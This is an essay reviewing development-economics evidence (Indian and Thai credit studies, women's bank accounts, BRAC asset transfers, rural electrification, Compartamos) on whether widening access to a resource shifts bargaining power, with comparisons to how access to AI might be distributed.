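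It also provides little evidence that borrowers stopped using their old lenders. At the first survey, the share of households with an informal loan was 5 percentage points lower in the Spandana neighbourhoods, but the difference had disappeared two years later. Informal loans also include those from relatives and shopkeepers, not just moneylenders. By 2012 the existing owners, who had gained most, owed about 12,400 rupees more to informal sources than owners with shorter access.

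Lenders that act on these findings could widen the gaps further. In Egypt, researchers used a survey of business owners to predict who would do well with a much larger loan than usual. Those they picked earned 55 percent higher profits, according to J-PAL. Choosing customers this way gives more credit to people who are already likely to succeed. Their neighbours would benefit mainly if the growing businesses hired them or bid up wages.

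## Where wider financial access did shift economic power

Some of the best evidence that microcredit can help people who never borrow comes from a sudden cut in lending. After Andhra Pradesh halted microlending in October 2010, lenders had to cut back in other parts of India too. Breza and Kinnan (2018), in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, found that wages fell in those places, which suggests that the loans had been holding wages up.

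### India's credit crisis of 2010

The state's order applied only to Andhra Pradesh, but the mass defaults there left many lenders short of money in other states too. Indian banks, which supplied most of the lenders' funds, largely refused to lend them more. The total value of microloans in India fell by about a fifth, or more than $1 billion, within a year. Borrowers in other states kept repaying and had not caused the shortage. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event, rather than a lottery, creates groups they can compare.

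Breza and Kinnan collected records from 25 lenders and calculated how exposed each district was to the crisis. For example, if two lenders each made half of a district's loans, and one had 40 percent of its lending in Andhra Pradesh while the other had none, the district's exposure was 20 percent. They then used national household surveys from before and after the crisis to compare exposed rural districts with unexposed ones that previously had similar amounts of lending, leaving out Andhra Pradesh itself.

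In 2012 the average household in an exposed district had about 1,300 rupees less microcredit than a similar household elsewhere, a drop of roughly half. Banks did not make up the difference. The daily wage for casual work was 6.4 rupees, or about 4 percent, lower. Households did almost half a day less casual work a week than the usual 3.5 days. Their weekly wage earnings fell by 86 rupees, or 10 percent according to J-PAL.

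Spending fell by more than the lost credit. The same increase in exposure that reduced credit by about 626 rupees per household reduced spending by 151 rupees a month, or 1,812 a year. That is about 2.9 rupees of lost spending for each rupee of lost credit. One reason is that a family that cannot borrow to repair its roof does not hire a builder, who then buys less from local shops. The 2.9 figure is rough because it combines two surveys and uses credit measured on a single day.

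Some employers probably gained from the crisis, since landowners who had never needed a microloan could now hire labourers for less. Before the crisis, other people's loans had raised the wages these landowners paid. That was a relative shift in favour of workers, including those who never borrowed, although Breza and Kinnan did not measure how much employers' profits changed.

The crisis also seems to have pushed people into working for themselves. Households in more exposed districts were slightly more likely to run a business but less likely to employ anyone, though the evidence for both changes is weak. Breza and Kinnan suggest that some people turned to self-employment because they could not find paid work. A rise in small businesses can therefore be a sign of weaker bargaining power among workers, and the same caution applies to studies that count new firms after the arrival of AI.

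The evidence that the loss of credit caused the fall in wages is strong for a study without random assignment. Exposed and unexposed districts had similar trends before 2010, and the results hold without the districts that border Andhra Pradesh. Lenders with no business in that state did not cut back in exposed districts, so lending fell because other lenders were short of funds rather than because of a local slump.

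However, the crisis had no detectable effect on the poverty rate, or on wages in urban areas near state capitals. Losing credit may also hurt borrowers more than gaining it helps them, because they make plans that depend on the next loan.

### How a trial can miss a rise in wages

Suppose a lender opens branches in half the neighbourhoods of a town where labourers earn 150 rupees a day. Borrowers hire more people, and labourers from the whole town compete for the jobs, so the daily wage rises to 156 rupees in every neighbourhood. A trial that compares neighbourhoods with and without a branch would show no difference in wages, so detecting the 6-rupee gain would require a comparison with another town.

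The Hyderabad trial compared neighbourhoods of one city, so it could have missed an effect on wages. But Breza and Kinnan found no such effect near large cities, so the trial may not have missed much. The problem is probably more serious for the rural trials in Ethiopia and Morocco. They compared separate communities, which makes a wage effect easier to detect if people work close to home, but the offer of credit changed borrowing too little to move wages far.

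Surveys may also come too late to measure much of the extra demand for local work. Researchers often wait a year or more after the loans begin, because businesses need time to grow, and by then borrowers have spent the money.

Market-wide effects can also hurt people who do not take microloans. J-PAL describes two studies, a randomised trial in Hyderabad and a non-experimental study in Karnataka, that found microcredit weakened social ties between households. People often borrow informally from those they know, and borrowing fell most sharply among households that were unlikely to take microloans. Average results for borrowers therefore leave out neighbours who lost a source of help, as well as labourers whose wages rose.

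Trials of AI will have this difficulty too if they compare workers or firms given AI with others in the same market.

### A million baht for every village

In 2001 Thailand's new prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, began giving a million baht, about $24,000, to each of the country's 77,000 villages. Each village elected a committee to lend the money to residents. Every village received the same sum, so a village of 50 households received 20,000 baht per household and one of 250 received 4,000.

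Kaboski and Townsend (2011), in *The Impacts of Credit on Village Economies*, used this difference as a substitute for random assignment. Their surveys covered 960 households in 64 villages and began in 1997, so they could check that smaller and larger villages had followed similar paths before the money arrived.

In the median village, wages rose by about 7 percent in the first two years. They rose for construction work inside the village, but not for construction elsewhere or for factory or professional jobs. This fits how people used the loans, as spending on house repairs rose sharply. Townsend told MIT News that there were "benefits for people who didn't directly get credit".

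The wage figures come from only 16 villages. Farm wages fell, which surprised Kaboski and Townsend. The gains in income and consumption faded after the first few years, even though villagers kept borrowing. The rise in wages may have faded too, but the wage data cover only the first two years.

The funds seem to have helped labourers bargain with local employers, at least for a while, without weakening the moneylenders or turning many labourers into business owners. Interest rates on short-term loans did not fall, villagers did not borrow noticeably less from informal lenders, and there was no clear increase in new businesses.

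### Wages in a woman's own account

A bank account can also affect bargaining within a family. India's rural employment programme offers each household up to 100 days of paid public work a year. In Madhya Pradesh, the programme usually paid the wages of everyone in a household into one account, which almost always belonged to the male head of the household.

Field, Pande and colleagues (2019), in *On Her Own Account*, ran a randomised trial in 197 clusters of villages in the north of the state, where few women worked outside the home. One group of clusters served as a comparison. In the others, women received one of four packages:

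- an account of their own
- an account and training in how to use it
- an account into which the programme paid their wages
- an account with both training and direct payment of wages

The government then began its own campaign to open accounts, which reached most women in the comparison group. So Field and colleagues compared women who received the full package with women who received only an account. Their results show how much controlling wages and knowing how to use an account add to the effect of having one.

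After a year, women with the full package scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of paid work, enough to move a woman from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. These women did more work for both private employers and the public programme. The trial had too few villages to separate the effects of training and direct payment, so it is not clear whether either would have been enough alone.

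The women who received at least one payment got about 7,000 rupees ($108) over roughly three years, about one and a half times what they earned in a year. The trial changed who received the money but did not raise the daily wage.

Field and colleagues explain the result through bargaining between husband and wife. Suppose a woman wants to buy school supplies and her husband objects. He can refuse if he controls all the money, but he has more reason to agree if she can buy them from her own account.

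The same reasoning applies to a woman's decision to work. In villages without the programme, 70 percent of women said their husband had the main say in whether they worked. Men thought that more than half of their neighbours would consider a husband a bad provider if his wife had a job. Greater bargaining power could have led women to work less, because they could claim more of the family's income. Instead they worked more, which suggests that their husbands' objections had been holding some of them back.

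The lasting gains went to women who had never worked for the public programme before the trial. Three years later they still did more paid work, mostly for private employers. They also scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of empowerment, mainly because they bought more things themselves and travelled to more places. Across all women in the trial, the effect on work had faded and empowerment had not clearly changed, perhaps partly because the state had started paying other women directly too.

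This is the clearest experimental evidence that a financial service changed a bargaining relationship. Unusually, the service helped the people who started in a weaker position, whereas microcredit in Hyderabad mainly helped existing business owners.

### Free accounts that few people used

An account does much less for someone with little money to put in it. In *Banking the Unbanked?*, Dupas, Karlan and colleagues (2016) studied about 2,000 households without accounts in each of three countries: Uganda, Malawi and Chile. They offered basic accounts to randomly chosen households, covered all fees for two years and helped with the paperwork. In Uganda, opening an account normally cost about $15, or half of what a person spent in a month.

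| | Uganda | Malawi | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened an account | 54% | 69% | 17% |
| Made at least five deposits in two years | 17% | 10% | 3% |

Bank balances rose by an average of $8.80 in Uganda and $3.90 in Malawi, but about half of that appears to have been money people had kept at home or saved informally. Evidence that total savings increased was weak at best. The trial found no average effect on business stock, or on spending on education and health, in either country. Dupas and colleagues did not run a follow-up survey in Chile because so few people used the accounts.

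When asked why they did not use the account, 80 percent of households in Uganda and 89 percent in Malawi said they did not have enough money to save. Distance mattered too, and high inflation reduced the value of any savings. In Chile, many people said they did not need to save, since pensions, health insurance and shop credit were widely available.

A minority used the accounts heavily. Active users in Uganda deposited an average of $528 over the two years. Dupas and colleagues write in the 2018 version of the paper that they cannot rule out large benefits for such users. For most people, though, the main obstacle remained even without the fees.

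### The dispute over M-Pesa

Supporters of financial inclusion often point to M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. In a 2016 article in *Science*, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack credited it with reducing poverty over the long term and benefiting women. Their research has drawn wide media attention and helped persuade development organisations to support financial technology, according to The Elephant's *Another False Messiah* (2019). The Gates Foundation and Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, which promotes access to finance, provided extensive funding for the research.

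Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere dispute the findings in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019). In a shorter piece, *The Curious Case of M-Pesa's Miraculous Poverty Reduction Powers*, they object that development agencies and many economists accepted the claims uncritically. They compare the enthusiasm for financial technology with that for microcredit in the 1980s, which also went beyond what the evidence supported.

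Kenyans chose whether to sign up for M-Pesa, so researchers estimating its effect have to rule out that the households or areas with better access would have prospered anyway. The research's funding is a reason to check the findings carefully, but it does not make them wrong. A real fall in poverty would be a gain in absolute terms, but it would not show how much power the company running the payments had gained over its users.

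### Conditions for a shift in power

The evidence on wages comes from natural experiments, while the evidence on accounts comes from lotteries.

| Study | Design | What people received | Whose bargaining position it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breza and Kinnan | Natural experiment | Loans, which then shrank across whole districts | Labourers against employers |
| Kaboski and Townsend | Natural experiment | Village loan funds, averaging 12% of village income | Labourers against employers |
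| Field and colleagues | Randomised trial | Their own wages, with training | Wives against husbands |
| Dupas and colleagues | Randomised trial | A free account, with no new income | No particular relationship |

Scale appears to matter, and it can mean the number of people affected or the size of the change for each person. The average loss of credit in India was only about a week and a half of a household's wages, but it affected wages because it hit whole districts at once. In Madhya Pradesh, the size of the payments relative to the women's earnings mattered more than the number of women in each village.

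Kochar, Nagabhushana and colleagues (2022), in *Financial access and women's role in household decisions*, similarly found that larger loans from Indian self-help groups, in which women save and borrow together, gave members considerably more say at home. They suggest that most groups lend too little to have this effect, which could help explain why microcredit trials rarely found one. Their study relied on differences in the timing and size of loans rather than random assignment.

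Users also need control over the resource. *Trapped by the Lack of Control Over Savings*, a study from Pakistan, notes that women in many places open accounts but seldom use them, and that a weak position at home may be one reason. J-PAL reports that women who received business loans in a private mobile account earned 15 percent higher profits than women who received the loans in cash, because they faced less pressure to share the money. In the Indian and Thai credit studies, borrowers could spend much of the money as they wished, and their spending on local work helped labourers without loans.

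Finally, the resource has to improve someone's alternatives in a particular relationship, which a free account with nothing in it does not do.

This last condition could make AI very different from credit. Loans raised wages because borrowers hired people and paid for local services. If a shopkeeper uses AI to do work she would otherwise have paid someone to do, she may gain while the worker loses bargaining power, even if both have the same tool.

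## Whether missing assets explain the weak results

In Hyderabad, microcredit helped people who already ran a business and did almost nothing for everyone else. Perhaps the others lacked something that a small loan could not buy, as Teece's theory of complementary assets would suggest. If so, programmes that supply the missing thing should do better than ordinary credit. Several trials allow a comparison because each supplied something different.

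### Capital without a debt

A microloan gives a business capital, but the owner pays interest and has to start repaying almost at once. A grant doesn't have to be repaid. *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2008) measured the effect of capital alone, using a lottery to award grants among 408 very small businesses in Sri Lanka. About half were shops, and the rest were in trades such as sewing, lace-making and bicycle repair. None had paid employees when the researchers selected them. The winners received 10,000 or 20,000 rupees (about $100 or $200), in cash or as equipment and stock of their choice. The smaller grant equalled about three months' profit for a typical owner.

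Over the next two years, monthly profits rose by about 541 rupees for every 10,000 rupees granted. After allowing for the extra hours some owners worked, de Mel and colleagues estimated a return on capital of 4.6 to 5.3 percent a month, or 55 to 63 percent a year. Lenders charged less than that in five of the six microcredit trials. These owners were short of capital, and on paper their extra profits would have covered the cost of an ordinary microloan.

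The repayment schedule could still have made such a loan hard to use. Suppose an owner borrows 10,000 rupees and repays it in twelve equal monthly instalments. Even without interest, each instalment is 833 rupees, while the extra profit is 541 a month. The owner has to find the other 292 from household income or by selling stock, even though the investment is a good one.

*Measuring marginal returns in microenterprises experimentally*, a follow-up to the trial, reports that monthly profits rose by about 9 percent of the grant in men's businesses but did not rise in women's. Most microlenders lend mainly to women, so many of their customers may have been held back by something other than a shortage of capital. J-PAL describes a reanalysis of three trials of loans and grants, which found that women earned more from new capital when theirs was the household's only business. Women in other households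 may have had to compete with their husbands' businesses for the money.

The comparison between grants and loans is also imperfect. PEDL, a research programme on businesses in poor countries, notes that the microcredit trials measured effects only on marginal borrowers, whereas the Sri Lankan lottery covered business owners whether or not they wanted a loan. But because all of these owners already had a business, the lottery provides no evidence on whether a grant would help someone start one.

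### Time before the first repayment

*Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?* (Field, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Kolkata that tested the repayment schedule directly. A lender made loans of 4,000 to 10,000 rupees ($90 to $225) to 845 women in groups of five. Half the groups began repaying after two weeks, as usual, and the rest had a two-month grace period. The total interest was the same, and once repayments began, everyone paid every two weeks.

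The most common loan was 8,000 rupees, repaid over 44 weeks. By the end of week 8, a borrower on the usual terms had repaid about 1,450 rupees, excluding interest. Borrowers expected these early payments and set aside part of the loan to cover them. One woman who sold saris told the researchers that in a slow month she might earn 300 rupees and owe 500. With two months' grace, she felt safe spending the whole loan on stock, and she got a better wholesale price for buying more.

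The grace period did not increase the loan, but borrowers who had it invested about 6 percent more in their businesses at first and were more than twice as likely to start a new one. Nearly three years later, their weekly profits were 41 percent higher than those of the other borrowers, and their household income was 19.5 percent higher.

The grace period gave borrowers time, which richer borrowers would have got from savings. Field and colleagues found that women with fewer ways to cope with a bad month benefited more, as the missing-assets explanation predicts. But the result also supports the simpler explanation that ordinary microloans were poorly suited to investing in a business.

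Lenders had a reason to keep the usual terms. Borrowers with the grace period were more than three times as likely to default. Field and colleagues calculated that a lender could break even by charging 17.5 percent interest on the usual loan and 37 percent on one with a grace period, as long as the easier terms did not make borrowers less careful or attract riskier ones. If the terms had even a modest effect of either kind, no pair of interest rates would let the lender break even. The terms that were best for the lender therefore ruled out some of the most profitable uses of the money.

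Later trials of flexible repayment mostly found similar results, according to J-PAL. In Bangladesh, borrowers who could postpone two payments had 17 percent higher household income and defaulted less. In Colombia, where the lender let first-time borrowers postpone payments, profits did not change and defaults rose. More time to repay seems to help mainly people who already know how to use a loan.

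### Livestock, training and income support together

The poorest households may lack several things at once. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, designed a programme to provide them together, and other organisations copied it. *A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of the programme in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Households received a productive asset such as livestock, temporary support to buy food and other basics, training, regular coaching, encouragement to save, and health education or services. The temporary support gave them less reason to sell their animals when money ran short.

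Banerjee and colleagues studied 10,495 participants and found significant gains in ten areas, including income, assets, food security and political involvement. Households also spent more, mostly because they earned more from self-employment, and the improvement lasted at least a year after the programme ended. The microcredit trials, by contrast, had found no significant rise in household income in any country.

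The package also gave each household far more than a loan did, and households would probably have gained something from any gift of that size. The missing-assets explanation makes a more specific claim, that the parts are worth more together than separately:

gain from combining = effect of the package − effect of the asset alone − effect of the support alone

Suppose the package raises income by 10. If the asset alone would have added 6 and the support alone 4, combining them adds nothing extra. If each alone would have added 1, combining them adds an extra 8, and a programme that supplied only one would look like a failure. The six-country trial compared the whole package with nothing, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

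*The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* (Karlan, Raswan and Udry, 2026) summarises other trials that did test some of the parts. In Ghana, households that received only goats had no lasting gains, so the animals apparently needed the rest of the package to have a lasting effect. Elsewhere, a programme with strong psychological and social support but no large transfer did about as well as the full version. Another programme, focused on saving and changing behaviour, also had strong results with only tiny transfers. These findings suggest that the asset was not always the most important part.

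### A cow without a cart

The most precise claim about missing assets comes from *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022), which followed about 6,000 extremely poor households in Bangladesh for eleven years. BRAC's own programme offered half of them an asset worth about $490, adjusted for local prices, along with training and some income support. Nearly all the households offered an asset chose a cow.

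Balboni and colleagues estimated that households needed productive assets worth 9,309 taka ($504) to keep building wealth. The typical cow was worth 9,000 taka, so a household that owned only a cow was about 300 taka short, roughly the price of a cart or a livestock shed. A cart let a family sell milk at a better price in a distant market, and without one the family might not earn enough to keep its cow healthy. Nobody could rent a cart for one day a week, so the poorest households could not acquire one gradually.

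The programme lifted 66 percent of the households above the threshold. Over the next four years, their assets grew by an average of 16 percent, while the assets of those below it shrank by 14 percent. At those rates, a household that starts with 9,500 taka ends with 11,020, and one that starts with 9,000 ends with 7,740, so the gap between them grows from 500 taka to 3,280. After eleven years, the difference in assets between the two groups was about 10,000 taka larger than at the start. Balboni and colleagues calculate that a first microloan from BRAC, usually worth $100 to $200, would have lifted fewer than 20 percent of these households above the threshold.

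Karlan and colleagues dispute this finding. They applied the same analysis to seven similar programmes, including the six from the 2015 trial, and found no threshold in any of them. They then reanalysed the Bangladeshi data and raised two objections.

First, Balboni and colleagues used logarithms, which measure proportional change and limit the influence of a few very rich households. But zero has no logarithm, and 8.4 percent of households reported owning no assets after four years. The usual remedy is to add 1 to every figure, but the result then depends on the unit of measurement. The table shows how many households would have to double their 9,000 taka to keep the average logarithm unchanged when one household loses a 9,000-taka cow.

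| Measure of assets | Households that must double their assets to offset one that loses everything |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of (thousands of taka + 1), as in the 2022 study | 3.6 |
| Logarithm of (tens of thousands of taka + 1) | 1.7 |
| Logarithm of (taka + 1) | 13.1 |
| Taka, without logarithms | 1 |

Giving more weight to total losses makes the average household appear to do worse. When wealth is measured simply in taka, households at every starting level are richer on average after four years, and the threshold disappears.

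The second objection is that a good location could explain much of what looked like the effect of owning a cart. Almost everyone got a cow, but the study valued it at the local price, so the households that seemed to start just above the threshold tended to live where cows were expensive. Those areas had less river erosion, more electricity and better-educated households. According to the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*, by the economist David McKenzie, poor households there accumulated assets faster even without the programme.

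Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) reply in *Why do people stay poor?* that measuring in plain taka describes the average household, while measuring in logarithms describes the typical one, so the two should produce different results. They now put more weight on the comparison with villages that had not yet received the programme, and on households continuing to diverge for eleven years. They also cite Edward Jee's analysis of 27 trials, which found signs of poverty traps in about half. They concede that they cannot tell which households were trapped or where those households live.

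Both sides accept that the programme produced large average gains, and Karlan and colleagues believe that a threshold exists for some households. It is still unclear whether one threshold explains a whole population's poverty. Any such threshold would be low. McKenzie notes that even the households that got ahead were heading for assets of only about $800. He thinks poor schooling and a bad location held these women back more than not having a cow did, and he points to a similar programme in India where much of the lasting gain came from migration to better-paid jobs.

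The programme did shift bargaining power in one respect. Balboni and colleagues report that after four years, women in the same villages who had not qualified for a cow earned 9 percent more for farm work and 11 percent more for domestic work than women elsewhere, probably in part because some recipients had stopped competing for those jobs. Microcredit in rural India also appears to have raised other people's wages, but through borrowers' spending and hiring.

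### Electricity without appliances

Altman and Pachocki compare AI with rural electrification and acknowledge that electricity's benefits were uneven and took time to arrive. They describe these benefits as coming through electric pumps, refrigerators and radios, which households had to buy separately. Electricity is a useful case for the missing-assets explanation because a power line does little without such equipment.

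*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020) reports a trial in rural Kenya that extended the grid to randomly chosen households and offered connections at randomly chosen prices. Demand fell sharply as the price rose and, according to an earlier version of the paper, was far lower than policymakers had expected. Households that connected used very little electricity, and the trial found no meaningful effect on economic or other outcomes. IGC's *The social and economic impacts of electrification* says these outcomes were measured about 18 months after connection, and suggests that red tape, unreliable power and a lack of credit held demand down. The effects might be greater in places with better-run services.

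India provides evidence on a much larger scale, from a national electrification programme that began in 2005 and reached more than 400,000 villages. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) compares villages just above and just below the programme's eligibility cutoff of about 300 inhabitants. A village of 295 people should be much like one of 305 apart from its access to the programme, so any sudden difference in outcomes at the cutoff probably comes from electricity. For larger villages, where this comparison isn't possible, the paper compares outcomes before and after electrification. That evidence is weaker because larger villages may have been changing in other ways.

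In the smallest villages, electricity brought no measurable economic benefit after three to five years. In villages of about 2,000 people or more, it doubled monthly spending per person, adding about $17, according to the University of Chicago's *Expanding Electricity Access Doesn't Always Increase Wealth, Study Finds*. Burlig and Preonas also estimated the yearly return on the cost of electrification over 20 years at zero for a village of 300 people, 13 percent for one of 1,000 and 33 percent for one of 2,000.

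One plausible reason size matters so much is that larger villages may have more of the things that make electricity useful, such as roads, schools, credit and people who can afford machines. Households did not buy more expensive appliances after the Indian programme, according to Outlook Business' *One in 13 unconnected small village gained access to power*. Preonas told Maryland Today that small villages might need clinics, schools or roads instead of electricity, or all of them together.

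The other reason is the number of customers. Supplying missing equipment will not help if the market is too small. Suppose an electric grain mill costs 3,000 rupees a month to run, and each household would pay 40 rupees a month to use it. The owner would need 75 households to break even. A village of 300 people might have 60 households, so the mill would lose money there even if someone gave the owner the machine and trained her to use it. A village of 2,000 people might have 400 households, enough for several mills.

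Supporters of the comparison with AI can reply that 18 months, or even five years, is too short to judge electricity. Many early electric factories replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The bigger gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The 20-year returns for India are not evidence against this, because they are projected from effects measured within a few years.

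This is a good reply, and other trials support it. In Hyderabad, the benefits of credit were still visible two years after the lenders had left, and in Bangladesh the cow took years to have its full effect. But in both places the gains went mainly to people who started with more. If AI follows the same pattern, its benefits could be large in the long run and still go first to those who can afford the equivalent of the appliances and the new factory.

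### Low demand, costly loans and small markets

A simpler possible explanation than missing assets is that most people turned down microcredit because they had no profitable use for it. The Sri Lankan lottery is strong evidence against this for men who already had a business, since they earned high returns on money they did not have to ask for. For women there, and for people without a business, low demand may have been a sensible response to poor prospects. In Kenya, too, households that could not afford appliances had little reason to pay for an electricity connection. Low demand can therefore result from missing assets, so take-up figures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

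The cost of loans explains only some of the weak results. Few small businesses could profit from borrowing at the Mexican lender's rate of 100 percent. But the Ethiopian lender charged only 12 percent, and household income did not rise significantly there either. The Kolkata trial suggests that when repayments are due can matter a great deal, even if the interest charge stays the same.

Small markets are the hardest explanation to rule out, because most of the credit trials did not vary the number of customers. Small markets may help explain why Hyderabad's new businesses, many of which sold food, earned so little. This explanation fits Sri Lanka less well, because researchers there found high returns even after accounting for how the grants affected nearby competitors.

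The trials give good support to the idea that giving people one resource often fails because they lack others, but much less support to any particular list of what is missing. Capital was enough for Sri Lankan men but not for Sri Lankan women, borrowers in Kolkata needed time, and goats alone did not help poor households in Ghana. A government that wants access to a new tool to benefit poor people would have to find out what each group lacks, which in a village of 300 people might be customers.

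## How elites capture a widened resource

Economists call it elite capture when people who already hold power take most of the benefit of a resource meant for everyone, or gain control over it. A programme that supplies what poor people lack can fail them in this way. Capture can happen when someone decides who gets the resource, when the provider gains power over its customers, or when the provider influences the laws meant to restrain it.

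### Loans for friends and voters

In Thailand's million-baht village funds, elected committees decided who could borrow. Vera-Cossio studied their choices in *Targeting Credit through Community Members* (2022) and found that households with economic ties to members of the village government were 20 percentage points more likely to get a loan, even after he accounted for differences in productivity, credit history and poverty. The committees did not favour the poorest households, the most reliable borrowers or the most productive businesses, according to his summary for the Inter-American Development Bank, *From Empowerment to Inequality* (2024).

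Vera-Cossio compared the loan terms each household got from the village fund with those it got from other lenders, to check whether connected households were better customers in some way the surveys missed. Connected households got larger and cheaper loans from the fund than from other lenders, while unconnected households got similar terms from both. This points to favouritism, because other lenders would also have offered better terms to unusually good customers.

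Some of the money reached other villagers through connected households, which lent to their neighbours. Borrowing by unconnected households rose by 30 percent, often from relatives. These informal loans cost an average of 14 percent a year, twice the fund's rate. A connected household that borrowed 20,000 baht at 7 percent and lent it all at 14 percent would collect 2,800 baht a year in interest and pay 1,400, earning the difference from its position. The neighbour might still be glad of the loan. Vera-Cossio estimates that ending the advantage of connections would have raised local output by 2 percent and reduced inequality by 9 percent.

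Credit scores would stop committees from favouring their friends, but they could increase inequality because households with good credit histories tend to be richer. Vera-Cossio suggests letting ordinary villagers monitor the committees instead.

*Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections* (Cole 2009) examines how state elections affected lending in 412 Indian districts from 1992 to 1999, a period with 32 such elections. Government-owned banks were supposed to lend on commercial grounds, but state governments appointed members of the committees that coordinated lending, which gave politicians a way to influence it. Because the states voted in different years, Cole could separate the effect of an election from changes in the national economy.

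Government banks lent farmers about 6 percent more in election years, and they favoured districts where the vote had been close. A district that the ruling party had won or lost by 15 points received 5 to 6 percent less credit than one where the vote was nearly tied. That pattern disappeared in other years. Private banks showed no election cycle, though they lent too little to farmers for a precise comparison.

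The extra credit had no measurable effect on farm output, and the volume of overdue loans was about 16 percent higher in election years than two years earlier. Some politicians also promised to cancel debts. In 1987 the chief minister of Haryana campaigned on writing off all farm loans under 20,000 rupees, and wrote them off after he won.

In this case farmers, not the elite, got the extra credit, but politicians controlled when and where it arrived and hoped for votes in return. Cole did not measure how many votes they gained. He also cites research showing that the spread of bank branches substantially reduced rural poverty, so a policy can help poor people and serve incumbents at the same time. A government that pays for its citizens' AI could similarly raise their free quotas before an election, although there is no evidence that any has.

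### Unequal budgets for AI

Commercial AI providers mostly ration their services by price. Frazier writes that the 500 largest US companies get additional tokens first, and he cites a Microsoft estimate that 80 percent of them use AI agents, which use many tokens. Asia Times' *Token inequality* (2026) describes shrinking quotas for most users while well-funded users are told to spend more. Wheeler (2026) warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that cheaper tokens may not be enough to close this gap.

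Experienced users also have an advantage. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) identifies investors, technology giants and "power users" as the clearest winners so far. The heaviest users have better tools, earlier access and hundreds of hours of practice, which a basic course in AI cannot replace.

Meta's planned auction would ration paid compute openly. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg promises that the auction will give everyone "the lowest price possible" and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". The essay does not give the auction's rules, but under a common design, both promises could hold while poorer users get nothing. Suppose Meta has room for three large jobs, the three highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid.

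| Bidder | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's law firm | $50 | Wins, pays $8 |
| Investment fund | $40 | Wins, pays $8 |
| Online retailer | $30 | Wins, pays $8 |
| Tenant fighting an eviction | $8 | Gets nothing |
| Student | $5 | Gets nothing |

The price is low, and the capacity goes to the people who would pay most for it. But a bid depends on how much money someone has as well as how much they need the service. The tenant could lose her home, but she still can't offer more than $8.

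An auction does have advantages over a village committee. Personal connections don't affect who wins, and a small business that can wait until demand falls might get compute very cheaply. Meta also promises a free version and enough compute for everyone. The result would depend largely on how much capacity Meta reserves for free users at busy times, because richer bidders would win whatever it auctions.

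### How a charity became a bank

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican charity that lent to poor women, mainly in rural areas. By 2000 it had received $4.3 million in grants and cheap loans and had about 60,000 borrowers. It then moved its lending into a for-profit company, which became a bank in 2006 and had 616,000 borrowers by the end of that year. In April 2007 the owners sold about 30 percent of their shares for about $450 million. They had paid about $6 million for their entire holding. These figures come from a report by CGAP (2007), a donor group that had given Compartamos grants.

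About two-thirds of the proceeds went to organisations with a public purpose, including the original charity and the World Bank's investment arm. Private shareholders, including directors and managers, received about $150 million. The bank received nothing because it issued no new shares.

Compartamos earned the equivalent of 88 percent of its loan portfolio in 2005, nearly all of it in interest from borrowers. CGAP broke down where the money went:

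| Use | Percent of the loan portfolio |
|---|---|
| Running costs | 36.4 |
| Profit | 23.6 |
| Cost of borrowed funds | 13.6 |
| Taxes | 11.3 |
| Bad loans | 3.4 |

Small loans are expensive to administer, so even a lender that made no profit would have had to charge a high rate. CGAP calculated that if Compartamos had earned the return on equity typical of Mexican banks, its interest income would have fallen from 86 to 68 percent of its loans. About a fifth of the interest borrowers paid was therefore due to the bank's unusually high profits.

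Compartamos had raised its interest rate to more than 100 percent during Mexico's 1995 financial crisis. When inflation fell, it kept the rate high to pay for expansion, which it could do because it had little direct competition. CGAP considered this defensible while Compartamos was a charity, since all the profit would eventually serve poor Mexicans. Once Compartamos had private shareholders, the same policy set their interests against the borrowers'.

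Compartamos and its shareholders replied that reinvested profits had nearly doubled the number of customers in three years. ACCION, a non-profit shareholder, argued that the money from the share sale came from financial markets, not from poor clients. CGAP answered that investors had paid so much for the shares largely because they expected the high profits from those clients to continue. It also thought the bank could have raised more money from investors with social aims and charged its clients less.

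A later experiment suggests that lower rates need not have hurt the bank. *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (Karlan and Zinman, 2020) tested rate cuts across Mexico. By the third year, cutting the rate by 10 percent increased borrowing by roughly 29 percent. Interest income would then be about 1.16 times its earlier level (0.9 × 1.29), before the cost of the extra loans. The bank's profits also rose, though the estimate is imprecise. Its competitors did not cut their rates in response, so the presence of other lenders does not guarantee customers a better price.

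### High profits without much harm to customers

*Microcredit Impacts* (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) reports on a trial in Mexico of loans from the bank Compartamos, which charged about 110 percent a year. The paper puts the market rate for microloans in Mexico at about 130 percent and notes that non-profit lenders charged rates comparable to the bank's. Exploitation for profit therefore cannot be the whole explanation for expensive credit.

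The researchers found no evidence of a transformation, for better or worse, across 37 outcomes. Critics had feared that averages would hide ruined borrowers, so the researchers also looked at the lower end of each distribution and found little sign of harm. Happiness and trust in other people rose somewhat.

A provider can take most of the gain without harming its customers. The trial compared access to expensive loans with less access, so it did not measure how much better off borrowers would have been at a lower rate. That difference matters more for the concentration of power than whether the loans made people poorer.

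### Dependence on an AI supplier

OpenAI also began as a non-profit and later moved to a for-profit structure. In the critical commentary *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that the company did so under legal challenge and now faces the pressures of an approaching share sale. The defence is similar too: private investment pays for growth, and hundreds of millions of people can use a free product that donations could hardly have financed. But investors will want a return, and a company has several ways to get one from customers who depend on it.

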